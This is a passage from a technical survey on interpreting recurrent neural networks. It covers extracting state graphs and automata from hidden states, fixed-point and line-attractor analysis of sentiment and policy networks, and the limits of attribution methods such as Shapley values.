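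Some evidence comes from real language. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* trained simple recurrent networks to inflect words in a range of languages, clustered their hidden states and turned the clusters into transducers, which are automata that also write output. On Cebuano and Tajik, these transducers were as accurate as ones that linguistics students had written by hand, at 86.5% and 93.8%. On Tagalog they were 38% accurate, against 78% for the handwritten version. However, the networks were trained to predict an output symbol at every step, with a penalty that pushed them toward a few stable states. Training on a single yes-or-no answer per string didn't separate the hidden states well enough on this data. A sentiment classifier usually learns from one label per review, so its hidden states may not form clear groups either.

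### Grouping the hidden states

DeepSeer's algorithm first runs the trained network over its training data and records every hidden state. A four-word sentence yields four hidden-state vectors, one after each word.

DeepSeer then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the hidden states h_t vary most. It keeps the top 20 directions and replaces each h_t with a shorter vector, u_t, that holds its coordinates along them. Clustering is easier in 20 dimensions than in 256, but the readout may depend on a direction that PCA drops because the hidden states vary little along it.

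A Gaussian mixture then sorts the shortened vectors into groups. It models them as a blend of n bell-shaped clouds:

p(u) = Σ_j π_j · N(u; μ_j, Σ_j)

where cloud j has centre μ_j, a spread and orientation given by the matrix Σ_j, and a share π_j of the vectors. Each hidden state goes to the cloud most likely to have produced it:

s_t = the j with the largest π_j · N(u_t; μ_j, Σ_j)

These clouds are the nodes of the graph. Wang and colleagues used 40 clouds because fewer lowered the graph's agreement with the network and more hardly raised it. The clustering uses only the positions of the hidden states, not the predictions the readout makes from them, so two neighbouring states in one cloud can lead to different predictions.

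To draw the arrows, DeepSeer follows each training sentence from node to node and counts the moves. A thicker arrow means a more frequent move, and a larger node means more sentences passed through it. The colour of a node shows which prediction usually goes with it. In the toxic-comment classifier, visits to state 39 led to a negative intermediate prediction 39,948 times and a positive one 5,046 times. DeepSeer colours the node red for negative, so the colour doesn't show that about one visit in nine led to a positive prediction.

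DeepSeer labels each node with the words and phrases that most often accompany it in the training data. For state 39 these include "stupid", "idiot" and "stupid and". Without these labels, a developer would see only numbered circles. DeepSeer also lists common paths through the graph. The network receives "hypocrisy" as three fragments, which take it through states 13, 9 and 9. The phrases "ignorant of" and "suck it up" follow the same path, though the three have little in common as English. Another list gives paths that occur only in misclassified training sentences. It included "...", "!!!" and "???", which suggests that the network had learned to rely on punctuation.

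DeepSeer adapts DeepStellar, an earlier testing tool that Du, Xie and colleagues describe in *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network*. DeepStellar also records hidden states and applies PCA, but it divides each of the k remaining axes into m equal intervals. Each cell of the resulting grid is an abstract state, so there are m^k states. Ten intervals per axis make 1,000 cells with three axes, but would make 10^20 with DeepSeer's 20 axes. Even two intervals per axis would make 1,048,576 cells with 20 axes. Most would be empty, but the occupied ones could still be far too many to draw. DeepStellar's published settings keep only two or three axes, for networks whose hidden states have from 128 to 4,096 entries.

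A grid can also leave a new hidden state without a cell if it falls outside the range seen in training, whereas a Gaussian mixture assigns every vector to some cloud, however far away. Wang and colleagues count the missing cell as a defect. It is one for a diagram, but it can be an advantage for testing, because a hidden state in a new place shows that the network is doing something its training data never made it do. Du and colleagues used their grid to guide tests of an LSTM that recognised handwritten digits. They altered images slightly and kept the versions that reached new cells. This raised the share of cells visited from 55% to 98% and produced 87,596 distinct images that fooled the network, compared with 2,219 from random alterations.

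### Transition probabilities and the Markov assumption

DeepStellar turns its counts into probabilities by dividing the number of moves along an arrow by the number of all moves out of the same node. Suppose a network visits state A 200 times. After 150 of these visits it is still in A at the next step, after 40 it is in B and after 10 it is in C. The probabilities are

P(A → A) = 150/200 = 0.75

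P(A → B) = 40/200 = 0.20

P(A → C) = 10/200 = 0.05

The network leaves A with probability 0.25 at each step, so a stay lasts exactly n steps with probability 0.75^(n−1) × 0.25. The expected length of a stay is

Σ_n n · 0.75^(n−1) · 0.25 = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 steps.

This calculation gives the network the same transition odds at every step in A, regardless of how it got there or how long it has stayed. This is the Markov assumption, under which the next state depends only on the current state.

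The counts can't show whether the Markov assumption holds. With 200 visits and 50 departures, there were 50 stays, averaging four steps regardless of how their lengths varied. If 40 stays lasted one step and ended in B, while the other 10 lasted sixteen steps and ended in C, the counts would still be 150, 40 and 10. Under the Markov assumption, a quarter of stays should last only one step, but in this example 80% do. A network that has been in A for ten steps should have an 80% chance of moving to B when it leaves, but here it always moves to C. The graph would therefore mislead a developer who wanted to know whether the network can get stuck in A, despite its correct counts.

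The underlying network satisfies a Markov condition, since h_t depends only on h_{t-1} and the current item. Grouping hidden states into nodes breaks this condition, because two states in the same node can differ in ways that affect later states. With an LSTM, clustering h_t alone also leaves out the cell state. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* avoids both LSTMs and GRUs on the grounds that their memory cells violate the Markov assumption, but that reason applies only to LSTMs, since a GRU has no memory separate from its hidden state.

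DeepStellar's arrows also don't record which item caused each move. Their probabilities depend on both the network's behaviour and how often different inputs occur in the data, so a new dataset could change them even if the network stayed the same. This matters less for a state trace, because an analyst produces one by running the network on a sentence and looking up the node for each hidden state, which doesn't require the probabilities.

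### Learning an automaton from the network's answers

One can also build a state graph mainly from the network's outputs. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, do this with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton by putting two types of query to a teacher, here the trained network. A membership query asks whether the network accepts a given string. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all strings and, if not, requests a string on which they differ.

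L* treats two strings as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation after which the network's answers differ. For the odd-or-even network, five membership queries are enough to propose an automaton:

| String | Network's answer | State |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | even | EVEN |
| 0 | even | EVEN |
| 1 | odd | ODD |
| 10 | odd | ODD |
| 11 | even | EVEN |

The empty string and "1" get different answers, so they need separate states. The other three rows show where a 0 or a 1 leads from each state. Every arrow now has a destination, so L* proposes the two-node graph.

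The network that adds up the 1s, described earlier, would give the same five answers, so L* would propose the same graph for it. L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers it has, and that automaton depends only on the function from inputs to outputs. This makes L* better suited to finding out what a network computes. Clustering describes the hidden states a particular network uses, so it could show the adding network's chain of running totals, and it is better suited to finding out how a network computes its outputs.

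Equivalence queries are harder, because no one can check infinitely many strings. Testing random strings is a slow way to find a disagreement when the automaton is nearly right. Weiss and colleagues therefore do use the hidden states at this stage. They start with a coarse partition of the hidden states and explore it in parallel with the proposed automaton. Two strings may end in the same cell of the partition but in different states of the automaton. Because the automaton is minimal, some continuation must lead to acceptance from one of those states and rejection from the other. The algorithm adds this continuation to both strings and runs them through the network. If the network and the automaton disagree on either string, that string is a counterexample for L*. If they agree on both, the cell was too coarse, and the algorithm splits it, usually into two.

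The algorithm verifies every counterexample against the network, so a concrete input justifies each state and a poor partition can't add a spurious one. A poor partition can still make the algorithm accept an automaton too early, and Weiss and colleagues don't guarantee that the final automaton is equivalent to the network.

They tried the method on 54 GRUs and LSTMs trained on randomly generated formal languages. It recovered the exact language in 36 cases, with a time limit of 30 seconds. They also trained a GRU on strings with balanced parentheses. Using the method's counterexamples, L* learned to handle one more level of nesting at a time and reached a depth of eight, compared with two when the counterexamples came from random strings. The search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had made no errors on about 44,600 training strings.

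An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the attempt to draw the network failed. After about three minutes L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. Their clustering baseline returned an automaton that rejected every string. This case shows that the queries can find errors, but not that the network has a readable graph.

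Vocabulary size is another obstacle, because L* must test every symbol from every state. The email task had only 38 characters, but a network with a vocabulary of 20,000 words would need at least 800,000 queries for a graph of 40 states. Clustering avoids this by using only the sentences in the data, which is probably why tools for language models of this type rely on it.

### Probabilistic automata and continuous inputs

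A deterministic automaton follows one path for each string and either accepts or rejects it, while a sentiment network outputs a probability. In *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) argue that simple deterministic models aren't expressive enough, and that adding enough states to fix this makes them unreadable. Dong and colleagues instead extract a probabilistic automaton, in which each arrow between states has a probability.

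They first cluster the hidden states with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres. Every training sentence then becomes a sequence of cluster numbers with the label at the end. For example, one favourable film review reads "film rival live fine little amuse-bouche keep appetite whetted" once its common words are removed. With two clusters, its sequence is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, P, where P stands for positive. The hidden state moves to cluster 0 at "fine" and stays there for the rest of the review.

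The algorithm then arranges all the sequences in a tree, where sequences share a branch until they differ. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with 100 sequences over two clusters, a and b. Eighty begin with a, so the arrow from the root to a gets probability 80/100 = 0.8. Thirty of these 80 continue with b, so the next arrow gets 30/80 = 0.375. The tree records the data exactly but is far too large to read, so the algorithm shrinks it by merging nodes that end in the same cluster and have similar probabilities for what comes next.

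This relaxes the Markov assumption. In the example with short and long stays in A, the first and second steps in A are different nodes of the tree. The network usually moves to B from the first but never from the second. The merging test should keep these nodes separate, so one cluster can become several states where its history matters. Dong and colleagues let the user set the required accuracy, then look for the fewest clusters that achieve it. They report over 90% agreement with the network on real datasets, compared with below 60% for an earlier deterministic method.

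Another limitation is that an automaton normally has a finite list of symbols, but a network that reads sensor data or prices receives real numbers. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, label each arrow with an interval instead of a symbol. The analyst first divides the possible inputs into classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. If four recorded sequences begin with 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3, they all follow one arrow, labelled [1.4, 3.39]. As in the probabilistic method, the algorithm builds a tree from recorded runs and merges its nodes. Here it merges two nodes only if they agree on whether to accept and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction.

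The resulting lattice automaton accepts every recorded run that the network accepted, and usually more, because an interval covers values that never occurred. Slimi and colleagues value this property for verification, where a missed behaviour can be worse than a false alarm, but they note that too few recorded runs can still produce an automaton that wrongly rejects some inputs. They tested the method on versions of the Tomita grammars that use numbers in place of symbols, such as one that forbids three negative numbers in a row. The automata had between one and four states, the same number as for the original grammars. These tasks depend only on which side of zero each number falls, so an analyst who divides the inputs at zero has already solved much of the problem. The method has not yet been tested on real measurements, where nobody knows the right dividing lines.

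### An insult, a video game and odd numbers

In DeepSeer's best-known example, the toxic-comment classifier seemed to forget an insult when it reached the word "quarters". The example comes from a usage scenario in which a fictional developer, Alice, looks up the node for that word, state 22, and finds that it is a positive state. Nearly all the training sentences with "quarters" are positive too, so she concludes that the network has learned a false association between the word and a positive tone. She plans to collect more examples and to try an LSTM with attention, hoping it will retain insults for longer.

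The graph helped narrow the problem to one step and one state, but the diagnosis is less secure than it looks. Of the 100,000 training sentences, 92,062 were positive, so the 28 that contain "quarters" would include about two negative ones on average even if the word were unremarkable. Only one was negative, but there would be one or none by chance about a third of the time, so the count is weak evidence about "quarters" in particular. Alice could learn more by replacing "quarters" with other neutral words. If the prediction still turned positive, forgetting would be the likelier explanation.

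A network that plays the video game Pong is a stronger example, because the researchers tested what they saw in its graph by altering the graph. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, converted GRUs that played Atari games into state graphs. They passed each hidden state through a small extra network whose units could take only the values −1, 0 and 1, and each distinct combination of values became a node. One version of the Pong player produced 384 nodes. Most were in long chains without branches, so the researchers collapsed each chain into a single arrow. They started from the full graph rather than the smallest equivalent machine because the smaller machine merged game situations that look different to a person.

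One decision point remained. The network reached it once per round and could then enter any of three loops, each a fixed series of moves that won the point. To find out how the network chose, Danesh and colleagues adapted integrated gradients, using a screen that led to one loop as the baseline for a screen that led to another. The map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. The two screens were almost identical, but the ball starts in a very slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the network's choice depended on that difference. A person looking at the map would naturally but wrongly conclude that the network was tracking the ball in order to hit it.

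They then removed the branches one at a time and let the machine play. A single loop was enough to keep the maximum score of 21, so the machine could win without using the screen. In all seven Atari games they studied, the machine could keep its score without any decision points. This doesn't mean that the original networks made no use of the screen, since most of the graphs did branch on it.

The games were deterministic, so the same moves always had the same results. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness, the graphs had many states that different games rarely shared. The simulated moon landing also kept at least 184 decision points, too many for a short description. For a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart from random starting positions, the method gave a readable rule that did use observations. The machine pushed the cart left until the pole's velocity passed a threshold, then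 pushed it right.

The odd-or-even task shows what a graph can add when researchers follow it through training. van Rossem and Saxe treated hidden states within a small distance of each other as one node, and extracted a new graph after every pass through the data. At first the graph had few nodes, and their outputs were random. It then grew into a tree with a separate node for every training sequence. There are 2,047 sequences of up to ten items, counting the empty one. At that point the network had memorised the answers and had no rule for longer sequences.

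As the error on the training data reached zero, nodes began to merge. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute this to the network's continuity. When two sequences require the same outputs, the quickest way for training to correct a prediction can be to move one sequence's hidden state towards the other's. All 103,460 merged pairs agreed on every possible future output. Once enough nodes had merged, the graph became finite, with every arrow leading to an existing node. The error then dropped for all sequence lengths at once, and the network gave correct answers on sequences of up to 10,000 items. In runs with too little data or large initial weights, the nodes didn't merge, and accuracy on sequences of 100 items stayed at chance.

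Occlusion could hardly have shown this change, because on a training sequence the memorising network and the finished one give the same answers even when an item is set to 0, so their occlusion scores are the same. The memorising network's graph is a tree that ends at the tenth item, while the finished network's graph is a closed set of states that works at any length.

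## The case for analysing the network as a dynamical system

Proponents of the dynamical-systems view treat a hidden state with 256 entries as a point in 256-dimensional space, rather than grouping it with other states as a state graph does. Each item the network reads moves the point. Between informative items, the point may settle, circle or drift towards another region. A map of these tendencies is a global explanation because it applies to every sequence the network could read.

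### Fixed points and eigenvalues

The map starts with the fixed points, the hidden states that the update leaves unchanged under a constant input. Researchers usually set this input to zero, to see what the network does when it reads nothing informative. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, traces the standard search method to work by Sussillo and Barak in 2013. A computer looks for hidden states that minimise

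q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, 0) − h‖²

which is half the squared distance the state would travel in one update. The search starts from hidden states the network visited while reading real sequences, and adjusts each one until it almost stops moving. Researchers also keep points that still move very slowly, which they call approximate fixed points.

The next step is to linearise F near a fixed point, replacing it with its two Jacobians at that point. Because these Jacobians are constant, it is easy to work out how a small displacement from the fixed point changes over many steps. Without input, each step multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector of the recurrent Jacobian by the corresponding eigenvalue λ, so k steps multiply it by λ^k. The displacement shrinks if |λ| < 1 and grows if |λ| > 1. A fixed point with eigenvalues of both kinds is a saddle, which trajectories approach along some directions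 and leave along others.

Setting λ^k equal to e^(−k/τ) gives the time constant

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

which is the number of steps until about 37% of the displacement is left. For an eigenvalue of 0.9, τ is 1/0.105, or about 9.5 steps. Small differences near 1 matter a great deal:

| Eigenvalue | Time constant (steps) | Left after 20 steps | Left after 175 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | almost nothing | almost nothing |
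| 0.9 | 9.5 | 12% | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 82% | 17% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 98% | 84% |

The odd-or-even network shows that fixed points need careful interpretation. An input of 0 leaves every hidden state unchanged, so q is 0 everywhere and the search returns the whole number line, without distinguishing 0 and 1, the only states the network uses. With a constant input of 1, q(h) is ½(1 − 2h)², which is zero only at h = 0.5. The network never visits that point, but the eigenvalue there is −1, so each input of 1 moves the state to the other side of 0.5, at the same distance.

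The usual justification for linearising is the Hartman-Grobman theorem, by which a system near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linear version if no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) mentions this limitation and adds that it hasn't caused major problems in practice. The limitation is still awkward, since a lasting memory needs an eigenvalue at or very near 1.

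### A running verdict on a line

In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied this method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained four network architectures on three datasets and examined an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews most closely. Its individual units seemed impossible to interpret, but two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variation in its hidden states.

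The search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a nearly straight curve that ran in the same direction as the readout weights. A hidden state's position on this curve therefore represents the network's prediction so far, from very negative at one end to very positive at the other. When the researchers started the network from a random hidden state and gave it no input, the state nearly stopped changing within a few steps. A line of nearly fixed points that draws in nearby states is called a line attractor.

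The eigenvalues show how long a word's effect on the network lasts. The slowest direction had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words, the next two had time constants of roughly 100 words, and the rest were shorter. An average Yelp review has about 175 words. After that many words, about 84% of a word's effect remains along the slowest direction and about 17% along the next two.

Keeping only the slowest direction, a word x that comes k steps before the end changes the final hidden state by

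λ₁^k · r₁ · (ℓ₁ᵀ J^inp x)

Here J^inp x is the word's immediate effect on the hidden state, ℓ₁ measures how much of that effect the network will retain, and r₁ is the direction in which it retains it. The researchers found that r₁ lay along the line. At fixed points all along the line, the term in brackets had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was close to zero for neutral ones. Since λ₁ is almost 1, a word's position in the review makes little difference. The researchers concluded that the network mostly counts positive and negative words.

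The linear description was accurate for single steps, with an error of about 10%, so the line explains what a typical word does. It can't replace the network, though, because the errors accumulated over a whole review and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the problem seems to be the approximation rather than linearity itself.

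Counting words also ignores their order. This didn't reduce accuracy on IMDB film reviews, where none of the four networks beat a bag-of-words model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word. On Yelp, however, the GRU beat the bag-of-words model by about 2.5 percentage points, and the line attractor doesn't explain how.

### How "not" changes the next word

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for the missing mechanism in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words in each review had lowered its accuracy by about 4%, and the other gated networks had shown a similar drop. The simple recurrent network's accuracy had barely fallen, as one would expect if it only counts words.

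They began with the artificial language mentioned earlier, in which "not" reverses the next four items. Some of its words carry a value from −2 to 2, and "extremely" doubles the value of the next word. The valued words moved the hidden state along the line. "Extremely" and "not", which they call modifier words, pushed it off the line into a region where later words had different effects. Removing one direction from the hidden state eliminated the effect of "extremely", and removing two directions eliminated the effect of "not".

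For real reviews there is no ready-made list of modifiers, so they needed a way to detect them. They started the network at a point h* on the line, gave it one word and recorded the resulting state h^mod. Then they compared the input Jacobian at the two states:

ΔJ^inp = J^inp(h^mod) − J^inp(h*)

The overall size of this matrix measures how much the first word changes the network's response to the next one. They computed it for the 10,000 most common words and found it was small for most but large for words such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". "Zero", "two", "worst" and "poisoning" also passed their cutoff, which they admit is arbitrary. "Zero" makes sense in restaurant reviews, where it often comes before "stars", but it is less clear what "poisoning" modifies.

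To find out what a modifier does, they defined its barcode:

barcode(x) = wᵀ ΔJ^inp x

where w holds the readout weights and x is a word that might come next. The product wᵀ J^inp x is approximately the amount by which x immediately moves the prediction. The barcode is this amount after the modifier, minus the amount on the line. In the artificial language, "good" is worth +1 alone and −1 after "not", so its entry in the barcode of "not" should be about −2. The entry for "bad" should be about +2. In the barcode of "extremely", "good" should get about +1.

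For the Yelp network, they calculated each barcode over 100 strongly positive and 100 strongly negative words. The barcode of "the" was close to zero throughout. "Extremely" made positive words more positive and negative words more negative, while "not" had the opposite effect on both groups.

The barcode combines attribution with the analysis of hidden states. It uses the same kind of derivative as gradient-based attribution, but the researchers evaluate it at two hidden states, so the difference shows how the state changes a word's effect. The barcode of "not" predicts its effect on any word that might follow, including words that never follow it in the data, whereas a heatmap of "not good" scores the two words in that phrase.

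To analyse the sideways pushes, the researchers collected the hidden states that followed the modifiers, removed any component along the line and applied PCA. Two dimensions explained 96.2% of the variation, with intensifiers on one side of the plane and negations on the other. The average time constants along the two dimensions were 2.6 and 4.3 words, equivalent to eigenvalues of about 0.68 and 0.79, so about 2% and 10% of a push would remain after ten words. This fits the observation that the hidden state took five to ten steps to return to the line after "not" or "extremely". "Zero" and "five" acted only along the faster-decaying dimension, which suits phrases like "five stars", where the modified word comes next.

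The usual plot of the hidden states did not show any of this, because the pushes lie outside the top two principal components. The researchers noticed them only by looking at the input Jacobian.

They then tested whether the network depends on these directions. At every step, they removed the part of the hidden state that lay in a three-dimensional version of the modifier space. Test accuracy fell by about as much as it had under shuffling, whereas removing three random dimensions made almost no difference. In example sentences, the network still added up positive and negative words but no longer responded to "not" or "extremely". This experiment is the study's best evidence because it changes the network's internal state and produces the specific failure the explanation predicts.

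The same analysis revealed two smaller effects. The network's initial hidden state lies off the line, on the side of the intensifiers, so the first words of a review have more influence. Removing this offset lowered accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, which is 68 fewer test reviews classified correctly. The last words also have more influence, because a word's effect on the readout starts high and takes about 50 steps to settle. Adding 50 blank items to the end of each review, to let the effect settle, reduced the number of test reviews classified correctly by only 20.

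Finally, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built these effects into a bag-of-words model. In simplified form, the score of a review is

b + Σ_t [ β(x_t) + m_t · β_mod(x_t) ]

where β is a word's ordinary weight and β_mod is an extra weight that applies only after a modifier. The number m_t jumps when a modifier appears and then decays exponentially. The full model has 400 modifiers and three extra weights per word. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

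| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| With modifiers that rescale the ordinary weights | 94.76 | 89.90 |
| With modifiers that have their own weights | 95.40 | 90.68 |
| With start and end effects as well | 95.63 | 90.75 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |

On Yelp, the fullest model recovered 2.06 of the GRU's 2.27-point advantage, or just over 90%. On IMDB, it beat the GRU but recovered only about 60% of the LSTM's advantage, so the 90% figure doesn't hold for every dataset. The model learned its weights from the reviews, not from the network, so its accuracy shows that modifiers can account for most of the gain on Yelp. The evidence that the GRU works this way comes from the removal experiment.

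### From two verdicts to many

A single line can represent only a choice between two classes. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020), Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues trained networks on tasks with more classes. With three news topics, the approximate fixed points formed a triangle with one topic at each corner, and a word like "football" pushed the hidden state towards the sports corner. The triangle needs only two dimensions because the prediction depends on the differences between the three topics' scores, so adding the same amount to all three doesn't change it. In general, N separate classes gave a shape with N − 1 dimensions. Star ratings from one to five needed only two dimensions because the ratings have an order. Aitken and colleagues could predict these shapes from word counts in the training data.

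In 2026, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found that the N − 1 rule held less well in networks that detect a user's intent, such as playing music or asking about the weather. Their first dataset, SNIPS, has seven intents with about 2,000 sentences each. The rule predicts six dimensions, but four were enough for a GRU and a simple network with 20 hidden units, and five for an LSTM. Trajectories started from a common point and ended in seven distinct clusters, one per intent. Each intent's readout vector (its row of the matrix W) pointed almost exactly at the centre of its cluster.

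The fixed points didn't match the seven clusters one to one. Each of the four networks in this part of the study had four to sixteen saddles but only three to five stable fixed points, too few for every cluster to have its own. Sentences in this dataset are short, so the network presumably often has to answer before its hidden state has settled.

The second dataset, ATIS, contains questions about air travel, almost 74% of which have the same intent, asking about flights. A GRU reached 93.7% accuracy overall but failed on several rare intents. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues used two measurements to investigate why. Separation compares a sentence's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster, on a scale from −1 to 1. Alignment is 1 when the readout vector points directly at the cluster's centre. The F1 score measures how well the network detects an intent,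 and a perfect score is 1.

| Intent | Training sentences | Test sentences | F1 | Separation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Aircraft | 81 | 9 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| Quantity | 51 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Airport | 20 | 18 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Distance | 20 | 10 | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.42 |
| Flight number | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
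| Meal | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

The hidden states for "meal" and "distance" merged into a dense region shared with other rare intents. "Flight number" failed for a different reason: its sentences formed a cluster, but the readout vector did not point towards it. A developer could learn from this that the fault was in the readout. "Aircraft" had a poor cluster but a well-aligned readout vector, and the network still detected it fairly well.

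Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues attribute the distorted clusters to class imbalance. That is plausible for "meal", but "airport" and "distance" had 20 training sentences each and very different results, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Many of the scores also depend on fewer than ten test sentences. "Quantity" does well on both measurements but has a low F1 score. Its precision of 0.38 means the network must have found all three "quantity" questions and given five others the same label. Separation and alignment describe only the sentences that belong to an intent, so they miss sentences wrongly assigned to it.

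### Motion that doesn't settle

A network that controls an agent does not produce a final answer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained such networks to navigate mazes and play simple video games. In the maze task, the agent saw only the nine squares around it. Each time it reached the goal, it was returned to the start of the same maze, but its hidden state carried over.

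After a few rounds the agent repeated one route, and its hidden state went round a closed loop. When the researchers disturbed the agent's position or hidden state, the hidden state soon returned to the loop. A loop that attracts nearby trajectories is called a limit cycle. Li and colleagues found limit cycles in simple recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, trained with two very different methods. When they ran pairs of almost identical copies for 1,000 steps, the gap between the copies shrank in trained networks and grew in untrained ones.

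Li and colleagues think the resets only partly explain the loops. The resets help to create the rhythm by showing the agent the same scenes over and over, but a loop can sustain itself only if it produces the actions that lead to those scenes. The team found loops that did this in trained networks but none in random ones.

Similar routes also had neighbouring cycles. The researchers looked for the dimensions of the hidden state that best matched the agent's behaviour, and the top ten each had a correlation above 0.7. They then took a state from a finished agent's cycle, kept only the best-matched dimensions and randomised the rest. With this state, the agent typically settled on its route after about 50 steps instead of 250. Randomising the best-matched dimensions and keeping the others removed the advantage.

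Li and colleagues argue that attribution typically explains single actions, whereas a cycle describes a whole strategy. Their evidence comes only from tasks with repeated episodes, and they expect other tasks could produce fixed points or chaotic motion instead.

For some networks, a search for fixed points with zero input finds very little. Without input, every trajectory of the networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* collapsed to a single fixed point, with no sign of the separate states the networks imitate. Closed orbits appeared only with random input, so the researchers measured how long trajectories stayed in each region. They traced the jumps between regions to a small set of "kick neurons" and confirmed the neurons' role by intervening on them.

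*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) examines the Continuous Thought Machine, a newer recurrent model that processes a single image over a series of internal steps. Its fixed point moves from step to step, and the hidden state follows one step behind. Over 128 images, the hidden state was on average 5.9 from the previous step's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one. Untrained versions of the model also had attracting fixed points. Finding a stable fixed point therefore does not prove that training produced it, and researchers need to compare trained networks with untrained ones, as in the maze study.

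### Lines and nodes

For some tasks, fixed-point analysis directly gives a state graph. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained networks to remember the last signal, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. A typical network had eight stable fixed points near the corners of a cube, one for each possible combination of signals. Saddle points between them directed the hidden state to the correct corner.

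The researchers turned this structure into a graph by making each fixed point a node. To draw the arrows, they started the network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded where it went. These nodes belong to the network's own dynamics, so nobody had to choose how many clusters to use. Across 2,880 networks of different designs and sizes, the graphs were much alike even where the shapes of the trajectories differed. (The comparison left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, fewer than 10% of the total, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it was.)

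A line attractor has no natural division into nodes. Suppose a researcher cuts the line into intervals of length 1 and makes each interval a node. A mildly positive word that adds 0.4 moves one hidden state from 2.1 to 2.5, within the same node, but moves another from 2.7 to 3.1, into the next node. If the states are spread evenly over the interval, the graph will give this word a 60% chance of leaving the node unchanged. Under the Markov assumption, three such words in a row would then have a 0.6³, or about 22%, chance of leaving it unchanged. This can never happen in the network, because three such words add 1.2 and the interval is 1 long.

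Shorter intervals reduce the error in the verdict, but the researcher still has to choose their boundaries. Casey's theorem doesn't help with that choice, because an automaton would need infinitely many states to represent a running total that can take any value along a line.

A perfect line attractor is an idealisation. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* that almost any small change to a network's weights destroys it. In a two-unit example, the line breaks up into either a single stable fixed point or two stable ones with a saddle between them. Without input, such a network would eventually settle at one of these few stable points, which would make natural nodes.

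But they also show that, under fairly general conditions, a slow "ghost" of the line survives small changes. The hidden state still moves quickly to the ghost and then drifts along it very slowly. So whether a network has a line or a few separate states depends on how long one watches it. The sentiment LSTM's slowest time constant is about 1,000 words, so a 175-word review normally ends long before the drift erases the accumulated sentiment.

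## Whether attribution can show what happens across a sequence

Critics make two charges against attribution. The first is that the usual methods compute the scores inaccurately, for instance by losing early items in a long sequence, which a better method could fix. The second is that even exact scores leave out what happened between the first item and the last, which no better method could fix. Either fault can produce a blank heatmap. The odd-or-even network is small enough that every score can be computed exactly, which makes it possible to tell the two faults apart.

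### Four 1s and no credit

Suppose the network reads 1111 and correctly reports 0, for even. To get the Shapley value of one of the 1s, set all four items to 0, restore them in a random order and note how the output changes when that 1 comes back. If it comes back first, the output rises from 0 to 1. If it comes back second, the output falls from 1 to 0, and the third and fourth places repeat the pattern. All four places are equally likely, so the Shapley value is

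(1 − 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0

If the input has k ones, the changes alternate in the same way, and their average is 1/k when k is odd and 0 when k is even. Integrated gradients computes ∫₀¹ (1 − 2α)^(k−1) dα, which gives the same values.

Every item in 1111 therefore scores zero, although changing any one of them would flip the answer. Shapley values must add up to the output on the real input minus the output on the all-0 input, which here is 0 − 0, and the four 1s must share that total equally because they have identical roles. The calculation is exact, so the zeros are not due to sampling error. The sequence 0000 gets the same heatmap, as does any four-item sequence given to a network that always reports "even".

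Occlusion does better on this input. Setting one 1 to 0 leaves three, which changes the output from 0 to 1, so each 1 gets full weight with a score of −1. But occlusion fails for a network that outputs "yes" if it has read any 1. On 1111, the output stays "yes" when any one item is set to 0, so occlusion scores every item zero, while the Shapley values are a sensible 1/4 each. An analyst would therefore have to know what the network does before choosing a method to explain it.

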